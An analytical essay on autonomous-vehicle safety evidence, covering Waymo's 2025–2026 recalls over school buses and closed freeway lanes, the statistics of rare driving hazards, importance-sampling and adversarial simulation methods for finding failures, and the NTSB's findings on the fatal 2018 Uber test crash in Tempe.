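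At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

The November fix was meant to stop the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped. In this case, the car stayed stopped until a remote agent wrongly told it that there was nothing to wait for. The recall software could not have prevented that unless it had also learned to recognise the bus's signals without help or to reject a wrong answer. This incident fits almost exactly Koopman's argument that remote agents have a safety role because their answers change what the car does next.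 The software is still partly to blame. It is troubling that the car needed help in daylight and clear weather, when the bus was using every signal it had.

The NTSB hasn't said how many of the other incidents involved an agent. It also counted five other vehicles that passed the same bus, most of them before the Waymo did. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and a comparison with human drivers might well make the company look good here too. The number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered, for Waymo and for other drivers, would settle the question, but nobody has published it.

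### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents followed a similar course. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

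Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, and that these two causes could act together. The June update improved recognition, raised the priority of construction zones and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

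Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic in every lane behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

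California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless service from the state's freeways on 11 November, concluding that it posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV had already accepted one round of restrictions and corrections after the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

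On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on the final remedy.

### What a recall repairs

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moving off while a school bus still has its signals on | New software, already installed |
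| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed in freeway construction zones | New software, installed by 29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | New software, already installed |

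The flooding recall began with an empty car that detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The hand-signal recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

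In several of these cases, the car had already detected what should have stopped it. It had stopped for the bus, detected the water or obeyed the officer, but then gave that information the wrong weight or discarded it too soon. More sensors would do little to prevent such errors. Better models might, which gives some support to the view that technical progress will solve most of the safety problem. However, the school-bus fault came with an update to the software's predictions.

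When ordinary cars are recalled, owners have to take them to a garage for a new part, and many never do. Waymo has the advantage of owning its fleet, and it can update every vehicle within a couple of weeks. The recall therefore often comes after the repair and serves mainly as a public record of it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles, all of it older than a November 2024 release.

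An inspector who finds a new brake hose in place can be fairly sure that the old defect is gone, but finding new software in place gives much less assurance. Engineers can correct the cause they found, confirm the correction on a set of test situations, and still leave the car with other ways of making the same mistake. Waymo defined the school-bus defect by its mechanism, a misplaced concern about blocking the bus. The 12 January incident had a different mechanism, so the car would still have passed the bus even if the repair worked exactly as described.

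A better test of a remedy would measure the cars' behaviour. Suppose that before a fix, cars illegally passed one in every 1,000 stopped school buses they met. By the formula used earlier for deaths, about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and about 30,000 would show that it had fallen tenfold. School buses are common enough for a fleet of several thousand cars to have that many encounters, and Waymo could report them to NHTSA along with the software version. Waymo could test freeway closures the same way, with safety drivers on board.

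Operating limits are a blunter remedy, but they do not require the software to learn anything. A car whose map excludes freeways will not enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo imposed limits like this on the day of the flood and the day after the May incursions. Austin asked for a similar limit, a suspension of driving at school times. Waymo had evidently not adopted it by 12 January, since its car encountered the bus at the height of the morning pickup.

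### Why the injury figures did not change

Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes none of this. It counts crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. It also excludes freeways, so even a fatal crash in a freeway construction zone would not appear.

Even a collision would hardly have changed the figures. If one of the Austin cars had injured a child, Waymo's total would have risen from about 183 injury crashes to 184, still 82% fewer than human drivers. One crash should barely change an average over 271 million miles, but this means the average cannot be used to tell whether the company has a problem with school buses.

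There were far too few incidents for the absence of collisions to show that they were harmless. At the usual 5% significance level, 23 illegal passes without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to 12% per pass. The 11 closed-lane incidents without a collision are consistent with a risk of up to 24% per incident. The true risks are surely much lower, but other evidence is needed to show that.

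Waymo's better argument is that its cars' sensors kept working as the cars passed the buses and could have detected a child. That probably makes a Waymo less dangerous in this situation than a driver looking at a phone. But the law requires traffic to stop because a child can walk out from in front of a bus, hidden from both drivers and lidar. The Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who came out from behind an SUV, even though it braked promptly.

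Violations and near misses are useful warnings because they are much more common than injuries. Waymo noticed the rise in school-bus violations within weeks of the August release, while a change in its injury rate would have taken far longer to detect, and a change in deaths longer still. But violations and near misses are harder to compare than injuries. Austin's higher count may partly reflect the city's cameras, and a car that edges forward as the stop arm folds is less dangerous than one that drives past a child in the road. Besides the number of incidents, a regulator needs to know how often the cars encounter each situation and how close each incident came to a collision.

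California has been moving in this direction. A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) describes the rules that the DMV adopted in April as the agency's most significant update since 2018, giving it a larger role in collecting data and new means of enforcement. With the freeway order, a regulator acted on incidents of this kind before anyone was hurt. It is hard to judge whether the order was too strict because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly.

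### Many rare dangers or a few

If Koopman's heavy-tail argument applies to the streets where Waymo drives, the problem is worse than any of these recalls suggests. The total number of rare events does not show whether it applies.

Take two imaginary worlds. In one there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, and a fleet meets each of them once per 100 million miles on average. The other has the 10,000 hazards from the earlier example, each turning up once per billion miles. Either way, the fleet meets some rare situation every 100,000 miles. The chance that it has never met a given kind after n miles is again e^(−rn), where r is now how often that kind occurs per mile. After Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the two worlds look like this:

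| | 1,000 kinds | 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events so far | 2,713 | 2,713 |
| Kinds never met | 66 (7%) | 7,624 (76%) |
| Events that repeat a known kind | 66% | 12% |
| Miles between new kinds from now on | 1.5 million | 131,000 |

If engineers perfectly fixed every kind of rare event the fleet had met, they would remove 93% of the rare events in the first world and 24% in the second. The fleet would have to drive about 2.7 billion miles in the second world before only 7% of rare events were of kinds it had not met.

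The share of repeated events helps show which world is the real one. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. That gives 180/2,713, or 7%, in the first world and 2,068/2,713, or 76%, in the second. Waymo could make this calculation from its own logs, using a period before its engineers had fixed anything. It would be difficult to decide what counts as a kind, though. A closed ramp in Phoenix and a line of cones in Burlingame could be one kind or two, and finer distinctions make the tail look heavier.

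Waymo's recalls don't settle the matter, and the two most serious ones are weak examples of a heavy tail because they involved common situations. School buses stop on American streets every school day, and road crews often close freeway lanes. The cars met these situations and the company studied them, but the failures continued. Koopman's argument holds even if engineers fix every danger they find. The recalls suggest a more basic difficulty, which is that the fixes may not work.

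A strong reply to the heavy-tail argument is that rare situations have not hurt many people so far. Waymo's injury rate includes harm from every cause, identified or not. In both imaginary worlds the fleet meets ten rare situations per million miles, and Waymo has had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Even if every one of those crashes came from a rare situation, at most about 7% of rare situations led to an injury. The upper limit for serious crashes is about nine in 271 million miles, so at most roughly 0.3% of rare situations led to a serious crash.

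If the fleet still has thousands of kinds of situation left to encounter, it has been meeting new ones at a nearly steady rate all along, and its past record already includes the harm that first encounters cause. On the same streets, a heavy tail of rare situations is therefore more a reason to expect slow improvement than sudden deterioration. I would not extend this to freeways, snow or a new city, where both the situations and their frequencies change. It also gives little reassurance about a single disaster, because an event that would kill twenty people at once adds nothing to the average until it happens.

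Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, so it would meet about 40 rare situations a week in either scenario. Claims Journal cites reports that the company plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. At the same mileage per car, the larger fleet would meet about 200 a week. The risk to each passenger would be the same, but cities would see five times as many incidents unless the software improved.

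### How fast to pass a school

The Santa Monica crash of January 2026 involved an ordinary situation. It happened within two blocks of an elementary school (NHTSA, 2026), where the usual reason to drive slowly is that children may run out from between cars. Waymo defends its car by comparing the speed at impact, below 6 mph, with the 14 mph it predicts for an attentive human driver.

That defence takes the car's earlier speed of 17 mph as given. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes from 17 mph to 6 mph uses up the distance in which it could have stopped completely from

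√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

If the car had been going 2 mph slower, at the 15 mph limit of the school zone that had ended about 40 feet earlier, the same braking would probably have stopped it before it reached her. This is a rough reconstruction that assumes steady braking and that she would have been in the same place.

The car may have reacted better than a person could and still have been going too fast. Waymo's model of a human driver approaches at the same speed as the car did, but a cautious parent might have slowed to 12 mph before any child appeared. Waymo's injury rate cannot show whether the car should have been going slower, because the crash counts the same either way. NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating.

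### When every car has the same driver

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped in the road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* includes a photograph of one. Waymo later said its cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. It said a surge of these requests had caused delays.

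In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car sends one request for help an hour and each answer takes half a minute, about eight agents are busy at any time. If a power outage raises the rate to one request per car every three minutes, the company needs about 167 agents. Cars stand in traffic while they wait for an answer, but injury statistics don't include these delays unless someone crashes.

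Human drivers also make mistakes in a power cut, but they make different ones. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a situation that one can't handle is likely to cause trouble for others. The freeway incidents fit this pattern. Of the 24 incursions Waymo has listed since April, 18 happened on four days, involving five, seven, three and three cars. Waymo nevertheless called the latest episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter.

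Clusters like these also weaken the statistical case. The confidence intervals on Waymo's crash rates treat crashes as independent events. That is reasonable for the three serious crashes, but seven cars following one another through the same gap in a row of cones are closer to one observation than to seven. An average over ordinary days also provides little information about a day when hundreds of cars fail together.

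Waymo could reduce the risk of another backlog by having its cars ask for help less often. That would remove the delay but also a human check, although in Austin the person checking sent the car past the school bus.

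## Simulation that searches for rare failures

A company's crash record takes years to build up, and part of it comes from software the company has since replaced. Simulation can test a new version before it carries anyone, but crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as they are on real roads. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) simulated a driverless car travelling 400 metres along a two-lane highway in ordinary traffic. The car crashed about once in six million runs. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million runs, or about 47 million simulated miles, which produced about 30 crashes.

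### Making danger common

Importance sampling is the usual way around this. The tester makes dangerous conditions far more frequent than they are on the road and then scales down the resulting crashes to compensate:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ cᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability of run i's scenario in real traffic, p, divided by its probability in the test, q.

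As an invented example, suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one run out of 10,000. The tested car hits it in a tenth of those cases and never crashes otherwise, so the true rate is one crash in 100,000 runs. A batch of 10,000 ordinary runs would contain about one hard stop and, nine times out of ten, no crash at all. If the tester instead has the lead car brake hard in half of the runs, about 5,000 hard stops produce about 500 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is

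(500 × 0.0002) / 10,000 = 0.00001

This answer is correct, with a margin of error of about 9%. Ordinary testing would need roughly 50 million runs to be as precise.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the test has some chance of running every scenario that can cause a crash, but the result of a single test campaign can still be far off. Suppose the tested car has a second, unsuspected fault that causes a crash once in 50,000 runs of ordinary driving. The true rate is now three in 100,000. About 5,000 of the test runs are still ordinary ones, but nine times out of ten none of them triggers the second fault, and the tester reports one in 100,000 with the same narrow margin. In the remaining cases, a single crash with a weight of 2 usually raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000. These results average out to the true rate over many test campaigns, but a company may run only one before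 a release.

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed to measure a danger the tester already suspects, but it does little to reveal others. Its usefulness depends heavily on how the tester decides which conditions to simulate more often.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Feng and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, left much of that decision to a neural network. The surrounding cars drove as people do in recorded traffic, except that at selected moments the most threatening one could make a hostile move, such as cutting in. The network set the probability of that move. In training, it was penalised for crashes that had large weights, which pushed it towards producing traffic in which the more plausible crashes were common.

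Standard training failed because nearly all the data came from moments when nothing could go wrong. The researchers deleted those moments and joined the rest together. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and only the network trained on the remainder learned to cause crashes. In one crash, a car cut in and made the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second car changed lanes from behind.

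In the trained traffic, the tested car crashed about once in 310 runs, roughly 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. The number of runs needed for the same precision fell from 190 million to 91,000, a factor of about 2,100. This speed-up is smaller than the rise in crashes because the weights are unequal and the crashes with the largest weights dominate the sum. By these figures, about 290 weighted crashes gave the same precision as 30 ordinary ones.

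To check the method, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million simulations in ordinary traffic. The weighted results matched these runs on overall crash rate, crash types, impact speeds and near misses. This is a good check of the overall rate, but the ordinary runs can have contained only about 37 crashes, too few to test the results for any single crash type well.

The researchers then tested a real Lincoln sedan, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic. The crash estimates reached the chosen precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have needed more than 20 million on each. That is a speed-up of about 100,000 times, though confirming it directly would take too many laps to be feasible.

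These results show that the shortcut gives the same answer as a much slower simulation, but they do not establish whether that simulation matches real driving. The tests varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so they included no fog or road works.

### Finding faults in a commercial truck

A tester who only wants to find faults and fix them doesn't need the weights. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to find the most likely disturbances that lead to a crash. Until recently, researchers had tried it mainly on simple academic driving models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the planning software of Torc Robotics, a driverless truck developer that supported the research.

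In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The second figure doesn't estimate how often the truck would crash in normal use, because the search was rewarded for causing collisions. Most of the failures it found were also variations on a single pattern of errors. A second method trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce errors that bring the vehicles close together. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors were much likelier to occur and more varied. The truck could have prevented five of the nine collisions by braking within its limits, so those five point to faults in the planner that engineers can work on.

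### An upper limit on the failure rate

A regulator needs a number as well as a list of faults, and preferably one that allows for bad luck in the sampling. The assurance company DNV describes a way to get one in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The method comes from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. A statistical model first learns roughly where safe conditions give way to unsafe ones, choosing each new test near the boundary it is least sure of. The tester then draws a share α of the runs from the region that looks dangerous and the rest from normal operation. Because some runs always come from normal operation, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is then at most

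Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results and N is the number of runs.

Dietrich and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that must brake behind another, where the true failure rate was 0.845%. The error in their limit on the failure rate shrank about tenfold for every tenfold increase in runs, compared with about threefold for ordinary testing. The gain was small for a simulated drone that had to stay within a band of heights. After a million runs, their method gave a limit of 1.38% and ordinary testing gave 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%.

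Both systems fail around once in a hundred runs, and the method looks less attractive when failures are much rarer. In the braking example above, with half the runs drawn from hard stops, the estimate after 10,000 runs is 1 in 100,000, but the 95% limit is about 170 in 100,000. Ordinary testing with no crashes in 10,000 runs would support a limit of 30 in 100,000. The method's limit is looser because the last term of the formula allows for crashes that have not yet appeared among the normal runs, where each would count double. The second fault was such a case, so the allowance is justified, but a company would need millions of runs to get a useful limit on a failure this rare.

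### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has also drawn test scenarios from fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results or why. Waymo excluded crashes with missing records, crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph and some others, which left 72 to simulate.

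Waymo replaced one human driver at a time with its own software. The simulation started the Waymo vehicle far enough back that it could not yet detect the other party, and timed its approach so that the two would collide if neither reacted. The other party kept to its course whatever the Waymo vehicle did. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 collisions without an emergency manoeuvre. It stopped at red lights, stayed in its lane and waited for a gap before turning. This is a real benefit, because drivers who fail to do these things kill many people. But a car that obeys the rules in simulation should avoid nearly all of these crashes, and these simulations cannot reveal crashes that the software would start in ways people do not. Scanlon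 and colleagues acknowledge this and say Waymo looks for such crashes by other means.

The other 39 simulations are a harder test, because the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 32 collisions (82%), made four less severe and left three unchanged, all of which involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind. With only 39 cases, the true avoidance rate could be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths through chance alone. Some assumptions made the test harder than reality, since most people brake or swerve before a collision. Others made it easier, because the reconstructions left out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the car's view or its escape, and the simulated sensors always performed at their typical level.

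### The attentive driver

Many of the drivers in those crashes were drunk, and others may have been distracted, so outperforming them is a low bar. Waymo therefore built a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran it through the Chandler crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022). The model's reaction time, which is based on recordings of real drivers, depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. It then swerves or brakes, reaching full braking force in under 0.3 seconds.

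The comparison covers the 16 cases in which Waymo's software had to respond to another party with an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo avoided 12 of the collisions and the model 10. Waymo reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. A difference of two crashes is small, but in all six cases where the model crashed, Waymo either avoided the collision or had a lower injury risk, mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of those six cases, the model had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

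The model takes over at the speed and position that Waymo's software chose, so it cannot show whether a careful person would have approached differently. In one case the model did slightly worse than the human driver in the original fatal crash, who was driving just below the speed limit, while the Waymo drove at the limit. Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica crash has the same limitation.

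### What the simulator can represent

A search cannot find a failure that involves something missing from the simulator. Engineers have traditionally built simulated worlds by hand, so those worlds contain only what somebody thought to include. A learned world model instead uses a neural network to generate what a machine's sensors would detect next, given what the machine does. Waymo (2026) announced a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates matching camera and lidar data for events Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

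This widens the range of possible tests, but a simulated elephant can look realistic without moving like a real one. Developers check world models by testing whether they rank versions of software in the same order as real-world tests do. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six versions of a driving system in its simulator and in real vehicles. The correlations between simulated and real results had magnitudes of 0.88 for hazardous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. With only six versions, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.24. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations for robot arms on four tasks, with scores slightly higher in simulation than in reality. Its tests started from positions within the range the simulator had trained on, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar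 situations, which safety tests most need to cover.

A simulator that ranks two versions of the software well can be used to choose between them, but estimating how often each version fails also requires its simulated failure rates to be accurate.

### Wrong probabilities and unrealistic people

The weights in importance sampling are only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If hard stops happen in one run out of 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the reported one, and adding more runs narrows the margin of error without correcting the estimate. A large fleet can measure how often common hazards occur, but if hazards are heavy-tailed, most of them are too rare for even Waymo's mileage to give a reliable frequency.

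Instead of measuring real sensor errors, Warner and colleagues assume the largest ones the specification allows, reasoning that a sensor that meets the specification should do no worse. This accounts for the size of the errors but not necessarily their pattern over time. Their model draws a new, independent error at each moment, so the chance that ten in a row all fall more than one standard deviation to the left is about one in 100 million. If a sensor instead keeps repeating its first error, the chance is about one in six. Warner and colleagues have not yet compared their simulated failures with real ones.

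A search that rewards collisions may also produce simulated road users who behave as no human would, and changing a car to avoid the resulting crashes could make it too cautious without making it safer. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) penalises hostile traffic for departing too far from normal driving. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide how simulated road users behave. Both methods should improve realism, although the second can only draw on the kinds of crash that people already have.

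Scoring can go wrong too. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an analysis that found that a public ranking based on the CARLA simulator counted many failures that were not the tested car's fault and missed some types of accident that happen on real roads.

### Tuning to the test

Developers use test results to fix faults, but the score then improves faster than the car's actual safety. In the braking example, completely fixing the hard-stop fault would probably reduce the estimated crash rate from one in 100,000 to zero, while the true rate would fall from three in 100,000 to two. Scanlon and colleagues warn that judging the software on the Chandler crashes alone would risk tailoring it to those crashes, and Waymo also tests it against thousands of other scenarios.

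World models make this problem worse if developers use the same model to train and test the software. Software trained in a simulated world where, for example, cars always yield slightly too readily will learn to rely on that, and will score well for it when tested in the same world. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model used for training cannot certify the result by itself. Xiaomi uses its world model for both purposes, so its comparison with real vehicles matters more than its scores in simulation. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping some scenarios secret and running them in a simulator the developer did not train on.

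The best check on a simulation is to compare its predictions with what happens on the road. In 2021 the Chandler study found that Waymo's software would avoid every crash in which a driver had drifted off the road, and that being hit from behind would remain a problem. Waymo has driven most of its driverless miles since then, and compared with human drivers, its cars have almost eliminated single-vehicle injury crashes but not front-to-rear ones. These results match the predictions only roughly, because the software has changed and most of the road injuries were much less severe. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to test the predictions about deaths.

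Companies could make this check routine by recording, before each release, how often they expect the new version to brake hard, get hit from behind or pass a stopped school bus. Waymo simulates its releases, but its August 2025 release reached most of the fleet with the school-bus fault. Waymo has not published whether its simulations left out stopped school buses or included them but got the car's behaviour wrong. Fixing an omission would require more scenarios, while fixing incorrect behaviour would require a better simulator.

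## The Uber test crash of 2018 and safety culture

No simulator covers every situation, so developers also test unfinished software on public roads, usually with an employee behind the wheel who is supposed to take over when it fails. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was doing this in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when one of its cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and the speed limit was 45 mph.

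### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 carrying Uber's own sensors and software. Its radar first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away. The table shows what the software recorded from then on, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
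|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
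| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and past positions, but it discarded those positions each time the classification changed. Two positions a second apart would have shown that something was crossing the road at walking pace. Without that history, the software treated an unknown object as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Under either assumption, it did not predict that Herzberg would enter the car's path until she was almost in front of it.

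The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It was also not programmed to assume that people might cross away from crosswalks, so it could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block, and their training included motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Despite this experience, Uber had not changed the software to account for people crossing mid-block. The company's crash record gave little warning of the problem, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars over the previous 18 months, another vehicle had hit Uber's.

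### Braking too late, or not at all

The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that the car could no longer steer around Herzberg and that only hard braking could prevent a collision. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in this situation, so that it could check that the hazard was real or the operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the second began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, which is what it started to do 0.2 seconds before impact.

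Uber wanted to prevent hard braking for hazards that did not exist, which was a reasonable concern given the risk of rear-end crashes. The NTSB accepted that a pause could make technical sense, but it criticised Uber for also ruling out hard braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Braking at once at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced its speed at impact to roughly

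√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s

This is about 17 mph, compared with the actual 39. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so removing the pause alone would only have slowed the car to about 35 mph.

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car with its standard system avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to get past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed greatly.

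### Why people watch automation badly

The operator, who was the last safeguard, had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the phone. On the same stretch of road during the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

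By the NTSB's estimate, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator's inattention therefore mattered, but this doesn't show that Uber could reasonably rely on an operator to stay attentive.

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully because it rarely fails. A driver gets constant feedback because the car drifts after a few seconds of inattention, but someone supervising a self-driving car can usually look away for a minute without consequence. Each uneventful minute makes the next glance away seem safer. The Uber operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research on air traffic control and industrial monitoring has found the same effect, and people are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often.

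Improving the software can therefore leave the combined system of car and operator no safer. Suppose a car needs its operator to intervene once every 100 miles, and the operator fails to do so one time in 1,000. The car will crash once every 100,000 miles. If engineers improve the software until the car needs intervention only once every 10,000 miles, but the operator now fails to intervene one time in ten, the car will still crash once every 100,000 miles.

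The operator also deliberately broke Uber's rules by streaming a television programme, and complacency does not excuse that. But a company that employs hundreds of operators should expect some of them to break such a rule, especially when the task is dull and doing so usually has no consequences. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job was.

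Drivers of ordinary cars have had the same problem more recently. In two crashes in 2024, Fords using the company's hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people in total. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed to both crashes. Ford's driver-monitoring cameras missed glances away from the road and could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that drivers using such systems are much more likely than others to look at phones or screens (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026). Automated driver monitoring can help, but it also has to be tested.

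### Decisions made months earlier

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other used a laptop to record what the software did. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording easier, gave both jobs to one person, and used the freed-up staff to run more cars.

The second operator had enforced the rules just by being there, since an operator would find it hard to watch television for 40 minutes beside a colleague. Uber did not replace that function. A second operator still might not have seen Herzberg, because that job also involved looking at a screen.

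Uber had the means to monitor its operators, because every car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash before it happened. Uber knew that phones were a problem, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it had identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. The stated penalty was dismissal, but Uber dismissed only nine of them and retrained the other nine.

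Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was responsible for both running the test programme and judging whether it was safe.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB gave as the probable cause the operator's failure to watch the road and supervise the software "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip" by her own phone. It listed Uber's failures separately, as contributing factors:

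- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

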